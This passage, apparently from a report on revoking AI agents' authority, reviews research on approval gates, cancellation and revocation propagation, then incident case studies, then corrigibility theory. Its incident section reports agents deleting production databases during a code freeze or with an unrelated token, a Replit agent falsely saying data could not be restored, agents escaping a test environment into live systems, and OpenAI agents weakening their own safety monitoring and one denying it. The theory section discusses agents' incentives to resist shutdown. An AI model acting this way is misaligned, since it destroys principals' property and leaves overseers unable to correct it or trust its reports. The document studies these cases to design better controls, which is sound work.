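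The agents' instructions named a staging site, with its own approval, to use if they lost permission to publish to production. After the refusal, the agent published there in 11 of the 12 protected runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed before they reached publication, so their runs provide little evidence about revocation.

The zero is partly a matter of definition, because the service refused exactly what the experiment counted as unauthorised. The 12 unauthorised publications are more informative, because the code passed its tests every time and anyone judging the agents by their finished work would have counted all 12 as successes. This also happened with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Four models each completed three of its tasks after losing their authority, and the official scoring gave all 12 runs full marks.

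### Pauses and cancellations that don't hold

The framework that runs a company's agent may not provide these guarantees. Many frameworks let a developer require the agent to pause for a person's approval before a sensitive action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested six widely used frameworks. In five, the pause held back the action awaiting approval but not others running in parallel with it, so those could take effect before the person answered, and a later rejection couldn't prevent them. The sixth offers only a review after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

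Khan ran these tests with small programs that contained no AI model, which shows that the fault lies in the frameworks. Its practical effect depends on the actions models call. In 215 of 1,200 runs with four live models, an action took effect during the pause, but the tasks were chosen because they tended to expose the fault. On tasks from τ-bench, models usually gathered information in parallel but made changes one at a time. The failure is probably uncommon in everyday use, but only because of how current models behave.

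Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool must ask before it acts. It follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It never releases an action that someone has rejected.
- It releases each action only once, even if the framework repeats a step.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run, including requests that arrive late.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs had an effect during the pause, and each change took about a millisecond longer. A small gap remains because SoundGate releases an action before the tool performs it. If the company cancels the run between those two steps, the tool can still go ahead. Commit-time authorization is stricter here because the service that makes the change also does the checking, but that service has to support it.

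#### Cancellation as a request

The protocols that connect agents to other systems don't guarantee that cancelling a request will stop it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server should stop working on a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation notice if the work is already complete or can't be cancelled. The notice can also arrive after the server has replied.

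Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that cancels a request should ignore any response that arrives later. If the company's agent cancels a request to publish and the server has already published, that response may be the only message reporting the publication. For longer jobs, the protocol's rules on tasks let the client delete its records of a task as soon as it has asked for cancellation, without checking how the task ended. An agent could therefore follow the rules and still leave the company unaware that the release had gone out. The company should have its software keep checking the task until it reaches a final status, and then check the registry directly.

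A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, is similar. The documentation for one A2A client, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, says the server will try to cancel a task but success isn't guaranteed. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, which documents an agent platform's A2A interface, warns that a reply of "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In MCP's task rules, by contrast, "cancelled" is the final status of a task that ended before completion, and the server acknowledges the request with a separate, empty reply. A developer who knows one protocol could easily misread "canceled" in the other.

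These protocols have to guarantee so little because a server that has handed a payment to a bank can't be sure of getting it back. But a company needs more than an acknowledgement to know whether a grant it has withdrawn can still have any effect.

### When has a withdrawn grant stopped having effects?

Suppose the release agent has placed an email job in the mail provider's queue. The company cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement. It then revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits. All three steps have worked, but the provider can still send the email because it has already accepted the job and won't check the token again.

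Zhu and Wang call the missing condition root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, from which all the other authority descends, and quiescence means that nothing can still use that grant to produce a new effect. The condition applies to one grant only. Other work can carry on, and effects that services accepted earlier remain. Establishing it takes several steps:

1. The issuer permanently retires the grant, so nobody can derive new authority from it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
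2. Each service that can produce an effect puts up a fence, a rule that refuses any later request relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for everything that might still carry the old authority. This includes tokens, sub-agents' tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and half-finished operations. The service must have ended or blocked each one, recorded that it accepted the effect before the fence, or moved the work to another valid grant.
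4. The services match up the messages between them. Every message that one sent must have exactly one recorded outcome at the other end.
5. A separate program checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because accurate reports from individual services can together lead to a false conclusion. An email can still be on its way even though the company's mail queue reported that it was empty just after passing the message on, and the outside provider reported that it was empty just before receiving it.

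The third step also applies to the mail agent that works for both engineering and support. If engineering withdraws its grant, the agent can finish a job under support's grant only if the system makes a new decision that support's grant covers exactly that job. Relabeling the job isn't enough, so the agent can't use support's permission for engineering's announcement.

#### When the answer is unknown

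The verdict can be that the grant is finished, that it isn't, or that nobody can tell. The last is the right answer when a service exposes no usable evidence. Suppose a mail provider won't list its pending messages, can't block them, sets no reliable expiry and issues no receipts. The company receives the same information whether one email is pending or none, so it could be wrong whether it concludes that the grant is finished or that it isn't. Zhu and Wang prove that no method of examining the remaining evidence can avoid this problem. Waiting doesn't help either, and their system never treats a timeout as success.

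A company's choice of providers affects whether it can fully revoke an agent's authority. If a mail service lets customers list and delete queued messages, the company can cancel any that the agent submitted before losing its authority. With a service that only accepts messages, the company can't know whether some will still be sent after the revocation.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with 17 small cases on their own software, without any outside provider. In the most useful comparison, a program had already scheduled an effect when the company tried to stop it. Cancellation alone let the effect through in both cases, and so did the cut without a fence in the one case that tested it. When the cut was combined with a fence, the service refused the effect, even after a restart. The fence at the service, rather than anything done to the agent or the issuer, prevented the late effect. The cases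 are too few and too artificial to show how well real providers could supply the evidence.

#### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study a narrower question with more realistic equipment. Many companies put gateways between their agents and tools, and each gateway keeps its own copy of what the agents may do. A revocation has to reach all of them. The paper divides its progress into six stages:

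| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a notice. |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice. |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it. |
| C4 | Every gateway has started to refuse the grant and has confirmed this. |
| C5 | No protected effect has come through any gateway during a set period. |

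Systems often report success at C2 or C3. To see what can go wrong after such a report, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud machines, with two receivers each passing revocation notices to four of the gateways. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so delivery appeared successful on the issuer's side. Of the 225 calls that agents' tools made in each round, 112 went through and changed a file or a database, compared with none when the link worked. The figures were the same in all thirty rounds and in another thirty on a second set of machines.

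The four disconnected gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, so the test's layout determined that figure in advance, and it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. The experiment shows that a notice can be stored and still go completely unenforced.

Liu and colleagues also let an agent choose its own calls, using GPT-4.1 mini, which is now well out of date. After a revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation was only stored, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 changes followed. The agent solved very few of its tasks but could still do things it no longer had permission to do.

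Sending the notice by a second route doesn't necessarily help. Once the receiver has acknowledged a notice, the sender removes it from its list and doesn't send it again. A company could instead keep each revocation pending until every gateway has confirmed it, and pause the agent's riskier calls in the meantime.

### Does every effect pass through the gate?

All these repairs assume that no effect can bypass the services or gateways that enforce them. Commit-time authorization protects only effects that pass through a service that applies it, and SoundGate stops only tools that call it before acting. The other two designs need a complete list of the services or gateways that could produce an effect. Santos-Grueiro states the assumption explicitly in computer-checked proofs, which include an example where a write outside the protected service breaks the guarantee.

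The assumption is weakest where it depends on developers' discipline. If a developer adds a tool to the release agent and forgets to route it through SoundGate, the tool still works and nobody gets a warning. Khan offers a program that searches the code for such mistakes, but it can't find them all. A better method is to have the operating system block every network connection from the agent's tools except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, which is inconvenient but safe.

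Even when its network access is blocked, a tool can write to a shared folder that another program acts on, or pass data to another program on the same machine. Khan tested three such routes, and all were open until a second set of operating-system restrictions closed them. Those restrictions can interfere with a coding agent, which has to write files to do its job, so the company also has to specify which folders it may use.

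Anyone with another copy of the company's npm token can publish without going through the gate. The company therefore has to revoke older tokens and remove any other workflow that npm trusts, so that only the gate has a working credential.

The gate can also fail to detect an effect that passes through it, as happened with shell commands in PORTICO. Or the policy may omit a relevant fact. If the company's publishing rules don't address whether the bug report was trustworthy, the gate will approve a release based on a malicious report, and every part of the justification will be valid under those rules.

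The assumption is hardest to test for services the company doesn't know about. In Zhu and Wang's system, a listed service that provides no evidence makes the verdict unknown, which is a safe outcome. But a service missing from the list doesn't affect the verdict, so the system could report that a grant is finished while that service is still acting on it. Liu and colleagues likewise exclude unknown gateways from their verdict. The company can look for omissions by comparing its list with its network logs and the credentials it has issued, but it can't prove that it has found them all.

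The assumption is more reasonable for some effects than for others. Publishing the company's release on npm requires npm's permission, so if only the publishing service has that permission, the company can be fairly confident that every publication goes through that service. It can control signatures and mail sent from its own servers in much the same way. But it can't be as confident about everything a coding agent might do with a shell and an internet connection. It makes sense to start with the few effects that would do the most harm and give each a single route.

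Even if the publishing service checks the release manager's approval just before sending its request to npm, withdrawing the approval after the request is sent has no effect. npm is an outside system that checks whether the service may publish, not whether the manager still approves. This is another reason for the company to stage the release on npm, where the manager can give the final approval.

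## What do agent incidents show about revocation?

When a real incident occurs, a company has to notice that something is wrong, then work out which credential is responsible and who can withdraw it, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides when an agent should lose its authority. Since July 2025, companies and their customers have disclosed several incidents in which these steps went badly or came too late. For each incident, it is useful to know what authority the agent or thief held, who could revoke it, how long revocation took, and what nobody could undo, though some of this information is not public.

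### Stolen grants

#### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a product that runs AI chatbots on corporate websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Thieves took the tokens and used them directly, without any error by the chatbots.

According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. They were copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected. The security firm Wiz says that on August 9 the thieves also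 got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

No single company could revoke all the access. Google revoked the tokens for its mailboxes and disabled their connection to Drift, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens for Salesforce. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked the Salesforce connections shortly afterwards. The connections were therefore revoked about 12 days after the first known data theft, and probably after the last theft too.

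Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference. Paganini (2025) reports in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* that the thieves also had refresh tokens. They could therefore presumably get new access tokens for as long as the grants lasted. Even if every access token had kept working for a full hour after the revocation, that would have added only about 0.3% to the 12 days that passed before anyone acted.

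Revocation also couldn't recover the copied data, which contained more credentials. The thieves searched it for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Each credential would keep working until its issuer disabled it. Wiz therefore advised customers to replace every credential for every application connected to Drift. The theft led to a second round of revocations, for credentials that Salesloft had never issued and couldn't list.

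Customers may have started that second round late. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft sent a notice on August 20 that reported a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their existing tokens. The notice didn't say that anyone had stolen the tokens. Google gave that warning on August 26. In the six days between, a customer that had reconnected Drift may have had little reason to look for passwords in its support records.

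#### OpenCode, October 2026

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. The company behind it also runs Console, a hosted service that lets a team share paid access to AI models. Console stores the team's API keys and adds them to requests, so the members never see them (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). This is a sensible way to keep a key from an agent, but it also puts many customers' keys in one place.

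On the night of October 16, someone got into an old part of Console that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode said the incident affected 1.4% of Console's users, all of whom had linked outside providers. It connected the incident with a large-scale distillation attack, in which one AI model is trained on the answers of another. The thieves may therefore have wanted the models' output more than anything else in the accounts. *OpenCode piraté* (Fernandez, 2026) cautions that nobody can convert 1.4% into a number of accounts without knowing how many people use Console. As of October 21, there was no reliable public total of exposed keys or of losses.

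Fernandez warns that disconnecting a provider from Console wasn't enough, because a copied key still worked until someone revoked it. OpenCode could email its users, but only the provider that issued a key could revoke it. A customer could request this through the provider's website, or the provider could revoke the key without waiting for a request, as Anthropic did. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's Lydia Hallie as saying that the company had revoked every Claude key it suspected of exposure. The report appeared on the evening of October 17, California time, about a day after the breach. It is unclear how soon OpenAI and Google disabled the keys they had issued.

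The thieves spent other people's money in much less than a day. One user reported an unauthorised charge of $400 on an Anthropic account, and another lost more than $1,700. In some accounts the spending triggered an automatic top-up. 杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*, mentions a Google bill of about €200 on a project that Google then suspended for excessive use. Usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic warned some users before OpenCode did. Even if a provider refunds the charges, the thieves keep the answers they obtained.

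Poireault relays advice from Safeguard, a software security firm, to test that each revoked key returns an error. A single error doesn't prove that a key has stopped working, though, given the delays Leon found at Google. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* recommends treating deleting a Google key as a 30-minute operation and watching the account's usage throughout.

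Composio, a company that connects agents to other applications, had a similar problem in May 2026. Composio (2026) reported that an attacker probably had access to a store containing 5,241 of its API keys. It revoked all the keys and acknowledged that this might have interrupted customers' live services. It also revoked what tokens it could for the outside accounts that its customers' users had connected, and asked customers to have their users revoke the rest. Passing on such requests takes time, and if a user misses the message, their credential keeps working.

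### Excess authority

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent, the app and its database all ran on Replit's platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the project was under a freeze at the time, which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system.

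The agent could still delete the database, so the freeze evidently hadn't removed its access. A freeze made up of instructions works only if the agent follows them. To revoke the agent's authority, Replit would have had to remove its permission to change live data. Replit was well placed to do this because it ran both the agent and the database, but nobody saw a need until the data was gone. Whether anyone then withdrew the agent's access, and how quickly, is not public.

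The deletion turned out to be reversible, although the agent had told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. On July 18, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The agent's false statement could have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it and started again with an empty database. People responding to an incident should check for themselves what they can recover.

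Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation removes access that an agent working on development never needed, and the planning mode lets a user get help from the agent without giving it the power to make changes, but none of these measures makes revocation faster.

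#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

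Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was a key for Amazon Web Services. Crane says it was a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and both print the same command, addressed to Railway. Crane and Railway blame each other for a good deal, so their agreement on this point is convincing.

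Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was long-lived and covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab also writes that the right scope existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious, whereas Crane says Railway offered no scopes at all.

The Daily WTF, a website about software mistakes, gives a version between these two. Railway's narrowest token was limited to a single environment but allowed any action there, including deleting its volumes. A narrower token would therefore have helped only if it excluded the live environment. A token created to manage the live service's web addresses could still have deleted the live database, because Railway's tokens could not be limited to that one task.

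Crane and Railway could presumably both have revoked the token, but neither has said when it was revoked. Revocation did not prevent the deletion, and even an automatic monitor that took 20 seconds to revoke access would have been 11 seconds too late. A shorter token lifetime might well have helped, because the token could have expired before the agent found it. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk.

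About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. But Railway also had disaster backups at another site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

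The data was restored too late to prevent disruption over the weekend. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. The repair took half an hour. Most of the delay came from not knowing whether a repair was possible, and a published recovery procedure could have shortened that delay.

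Railway's website already held each deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it. The older interface that the agent used did not, and Railway has since changed it to match. Railway also delays deleting backups. An agent with the same token could still order a deletion, but it would not become final for two days, which gives the owner a realistic chance to notice and cancel it.

### Agents acting beyond their mandate

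The PocketOS agent damaged its own principal's property, but in two incidents disclosed in 2026, agents entered the systems of organisations that had given them no task. In such cases, the power to stop the agent is split between its principal and the organisation whose systems it entered.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could stop the agent, and the government could close off whatever access the agent had gained. But the government could hardly do so during the about three months when it didn't know about the breach. It is unclear which credentials the agent used, if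 any, or how quickly OpenAI stopped it.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed another breach in July 2026. Stacker's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026) reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and spent days working through the company's live systems. No person chose the targets or the next step. The title suggests that the agents had working credentials, though it is unclear which ones or when anyone revoked them. Smith, who links the incident to OpenAI, cites reports that about 700 agents participated directly and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. These figures warrant some caution because Smith made an error about the PocketOS credential.

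If several hundred agents did share information, revoking one agent's access may not have been enough, because that agent could already have sent the credentials it found to others. Hugging Face could replace its own credentials, but only the agents' operator could stop the agents from looking for new ones, so both had to act. The incident lasted days, and a prompt warning from one to the other could have saved a lot of time.

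*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers two cases that OpenAI described on October 20. In both, an agent on OpenAI's own systems took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. For revocation, the agents' ability to weaken the monitoring matters more than their intent, which bears on whether they are corrigible.

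OpenAI was the principal in these cases and presumably could have withdrawn the agents' access at any time. But a company relies on monitoring to notice when it should revoke access. An agent that can weaken the monitoring can continue unwanted activity for longer, even without interfering with the revocation system. It is unclear how long the monitoring was weakened or what it missed in that time.

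### Which incidents become public

People hear about incidents when something goes wrong and someone discloses it. If a company detects a stolen token and revokes it within ten seconds, there is usually nothing to report. The public cases therefore overstate how often revocation comes late and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Disclosure also depends on who suffers the harm. Lemkin and Crane ran their own businesses and could post freely. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An employee who lost a database at a large company might have had to keep quiet. At OpenCode, customers could see the charges on their own bills. If an agent only reads data, as may often happen, the owner might never find out.

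Early accounts can also keep circulating after they have been corrected. Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data, and Smith's later article still says the agent deleted the backups, without mentioning their recovery. The article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells credential management, and says the company's product would have stopped the incident by flagging the Amazon key or blocking the deletion. The agent never used an Amazon key, and blocking the deletion would have worked only if PocketOS had routed requests to Railway through the product.

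### Faster revocation or a narrower grant?

These biases matter less for comparing the incidents with one another, because the comparison depends on the order of events within each one.

| Incident | Authority held | Who could revoke it | How long it took | What nobody could undo | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Salesloft Drift** | OAuth tokens for customers' Salesforce data and some mailboxes | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google | About 12 days from the first known data theft | The copying of records, including other credentials | Earlier detection, then revocation |
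| **OpenCode** | API keys for AI models | The provider that issued each key | About a day for Claude keys; unclear for others | The thieves' use of the models, though refunds were possible | Faster revocation, or a spending limit |
| **Replit** | Permission to change the live database | Replit | Not public | The interruption; the data came back | A narrower grant |
| **PocketOS** | A Railway token covering the whole account | PocketOS or Railway | Not public; the deletion took nine seconds | A weekend of disruption; the data came back | A narrower grant, or delayed deletion |
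| **Medicare portal** | Access to a data portal; credentials unclear | OpenAI for the agent, the government for the portal | Unclear; the government learned of it after about three months | The agent's view of any data it read | Earlier notice to the government |
| **Hugging Face** | Access to live systems; credentials unclear | Hugging Face for its systems, the operator for the agents | Unclear; the agents were active for days | Unclear | Earlier detection, and action by both parties |
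| **OpenAI's monitoring** | The ability to weaken safety monitoring | OpenAI | Unclear | Any gap in the monitoring record | A narrower grant |

Faster revocation would have limited the harm at OpenCode, where thieves were spending customers' money while the keys still worked. At Salesloft, it would have helped only if someone had detected the theft sooner, because the last known copying happened before the company confirmed the breach. The same is probably true of Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, the agent may have finished with the portal long before September, so it isn't clear that faster revocation would have changed the outcome.

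At Replit and PocketOS, the agents had completed the harmful act before anyone had a reason to revoke their authority. They should have had less access from the start, or their deletions should have taken effect slowly enough for someone to cancel them. OpenAI's agents also should have had narrower authority, because weakened monitoring slows every later revocation. Whether any agent should have authority over its own monitoring depends partly on which actions a principal should delegate at all.

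Narrower grants would have helped in the thefts too. If a provider had enforced a $50 daily limit on an OpenCode customer's key, a thief could not have spent $1,700 overnight. But even instant revocation would not have saved the PocketOS volume.

But a company can narrow an agent's access only so far before the agent becomes useless. Drift needed some access to its customers' records, and a coding tool needs a key that can buy a reasonable amount of model use. To stop misuse of the access that remains, a company has to notice it and know whom to ask to revoke the access.

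## Does revocable authority make an agent corrigible?

Making an agent's authority revocable doesn't make the agent corrigible. Corrigibility depends on the agent's own disposition, whereas the company can revoke the release agent's mail token whether or not the agent cooperates. Revocability lets the principal get by with a less corrigible agent, as long as the agent can't find a way around the revocation.

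### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
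4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new agents.

The fourth condition is important for delegation. If the release agent stops when asked but leaves behind a mail sub-agent that won't, it has not met the condition.

Nayebi (2026) explains that corrigibility is an appealing target because designers don't have to specify everything people value. They only need a system that stays open to correction if it goes wrong.

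Even this is hard to build into an agent that pursues a goal. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This agent can usually get more utility by continuing to run, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. Its designers might try to fix this by rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses a button.

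Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task. If it would get only 3 points for shutting down, it has an incentive to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it would get 20, it has an incentive to make someone press the button, perhaps by misbehaving until they do. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Getting exactly 10 points for shutting down would make this agent indifferent, but it would then also have no reason to repair a broken button.

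Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that would still benefit from deception has a reason to search for methods that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer a design in which the agent never has an incentive to deceive people or block the button.

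### Having one without the other

A principal can have complete power over an agent even if the agent has no disposition to accept correction. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so its goals make no difference to whether it stops. Similarly, if an agent has only one token for its mail access and the mail server checks that token at every message, the principal can revoke the access however strongly the agent wants to keep it.

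Conversely, an agent can be corrigible even though its authority is irrevocable. An agent that holds a copy of a plain wallet key may stop spending as soon as its owner asks, and even delete its copy. But the owner cannot revoke the key, and must trust that the agent has stopped and that no other program has a copy.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) lists three reasons why a capable agent might stay within limits: it values doing so, the system's architecture makes escape impossible, or the agent isn't able to escape. It leaves open whether an agent might also accept correction because it reasons that doing so preserves people's trust. Revocable credentials rely on architecture and on the agent's inability to get around it, so they become less dependable as agents get better at finding workarounds.

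A willing agent can also fail to stop completely. For example, an agent that obeys a shutdown command at 2:10 may have given a sub-agent a task at 2:05, and the sub-agent may still be working on it. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, and counts the shutdown as complete only when any sub-agents have stopped too.

A company has good reason to want both corrigibility and revocable authority. Corrigibility helps when revocation is slow, for example when a self-contained token remains valid for another 40 minutes. If a prompt injection has misled a normally cooperative agent about whose instructions to follow, the company can still revoke the agent's authority.

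### The off-switch game

An agent that serves its principal but is unsure what the principal wants may have its own reason to accept a veto. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show this with a simple model. An agent has an action ready but doesn't know its value to a human, which could be positive or negative. The agent wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

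- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth whatever the action is worth.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, the agent's expected results are:

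Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4 because the human prevents the action in the 40% of cases where it would have lost 10. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the action was good, waiting would still be slightly better.

In general, let *U* be the action's value and π(*U*) the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The agent's incentive to wait is:

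Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the expected value. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

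The result holds only if the human's choice carries information. If the switch operated at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. An agent that treats its principal's interventions as random interruptions therefore has no reason to allow them.

#### Late and mistaken vetoes

The agent's incentive also depends on how well the veto works. As an illustration, suppose that after announcing the action, the agent goes ahead unless a veto takes effect in time. The human never blocks a good action, but a veto of a bad one arrives in time with probability *q*. Deferring to the human is then worth:

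6 − 4 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*

With *q* at 1, this gives the original 6. With *q* at 0, it gives 2, the same as acting without asking.

If the veto is always timely but the human also blocks good actions with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*), which falls below 2 when *e* is more than two-thirds. In 100 such decisions, the human would block all 40 bad actions and, on average, more than 40 of the 60 good ones, so most vetoed actions would be good.

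If vetoes can be both late and mistaken, deferring is worth:

2 + *q*(4 − 6*e*)

Lateness shrinks the advantage of deferring, but deferring still beats acting at any *q* above 0 as long as *e* is below two-thirds. With *q* at 0.1 and no mistaken vetoes, the agent gains only 0.4 by deferring, so a delay that reduced the task's value by 0.5 would make acting without permission look better. In this model, a company that speeds up its revocation also strengthens the agent's reason to cooperate.

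#### When the human is unreliable

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They derive a formula for such cases. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

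Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrides the agent's best guess. An agent has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain and the human's choices closely track the action's value, and less when it is confident and expects the human to override it often.

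An agent that is certain of an action's value has a reason to bypass the off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the agent learns from the human's stated preferences. When the human's rationality is limited, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because the agent would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the loss grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from. They acknowledge that their model is also limited because the agent can learn the action's value only from the human. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn the value, and then decide for itself.

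### What if the agent's beliefs are wrong?

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent corrigible. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but left unsure what produces it. The agent might study which drugs satisfy people most and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. The designers' mistake was making inner satisfaction the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about how to achieve it.

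Carey (2017) makes this objection precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* by removing the assumption that the agent has a correct account of what it is uncertain about. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.

Suppose a programming error makes the agent certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. The agent also believes that the human blocks good actions 1% of the time. It expects 9.9 from waiting for the human's decision and 10 from acting immediately, so it acts, and the human loses 10.

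In Carey's own games, the agent has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. When the error coincides with the wrong circumstances, which happens 5% of the time, the agent causes a loss of 50. That reduces the average result by 2.5, while the best possible result of any single game is only 2. Carey then tries several remedies:

- **A shutdown instruction the agent can choose to follow.** The faulty agent ignores it because its own calculation favours continuing.
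- **A hard-coded shutdown that overrides the agent.** With a sensible human, the average result rises to 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the override works, it does so, and the losses return.
- **A payment equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned.** This works if avoiding the button costs the agent something. It fails if avoidance brings even a tiny benefit, such as freeing the button's parts for another use.

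Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against errors of this kind. The agent follows human orders for a set period and tests whether its model of human preferences predicts those orders. If the model fails the test, the agent keeps obeying. Carey replies that an agent unable to tell two actions apart could pass the test and still keep choosing the harmful one.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module whose code people can check rigorously, and which still works when the designers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The agent should also have no incentive to remove the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

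A resource server that checks each token provides part of what corrigibility requires. Like Carey's module, it can override the agent regardless of what the agent believes, and it has the added advantage of running on a different machine. But it doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to find another route.

### What if the agent has goals of its own?

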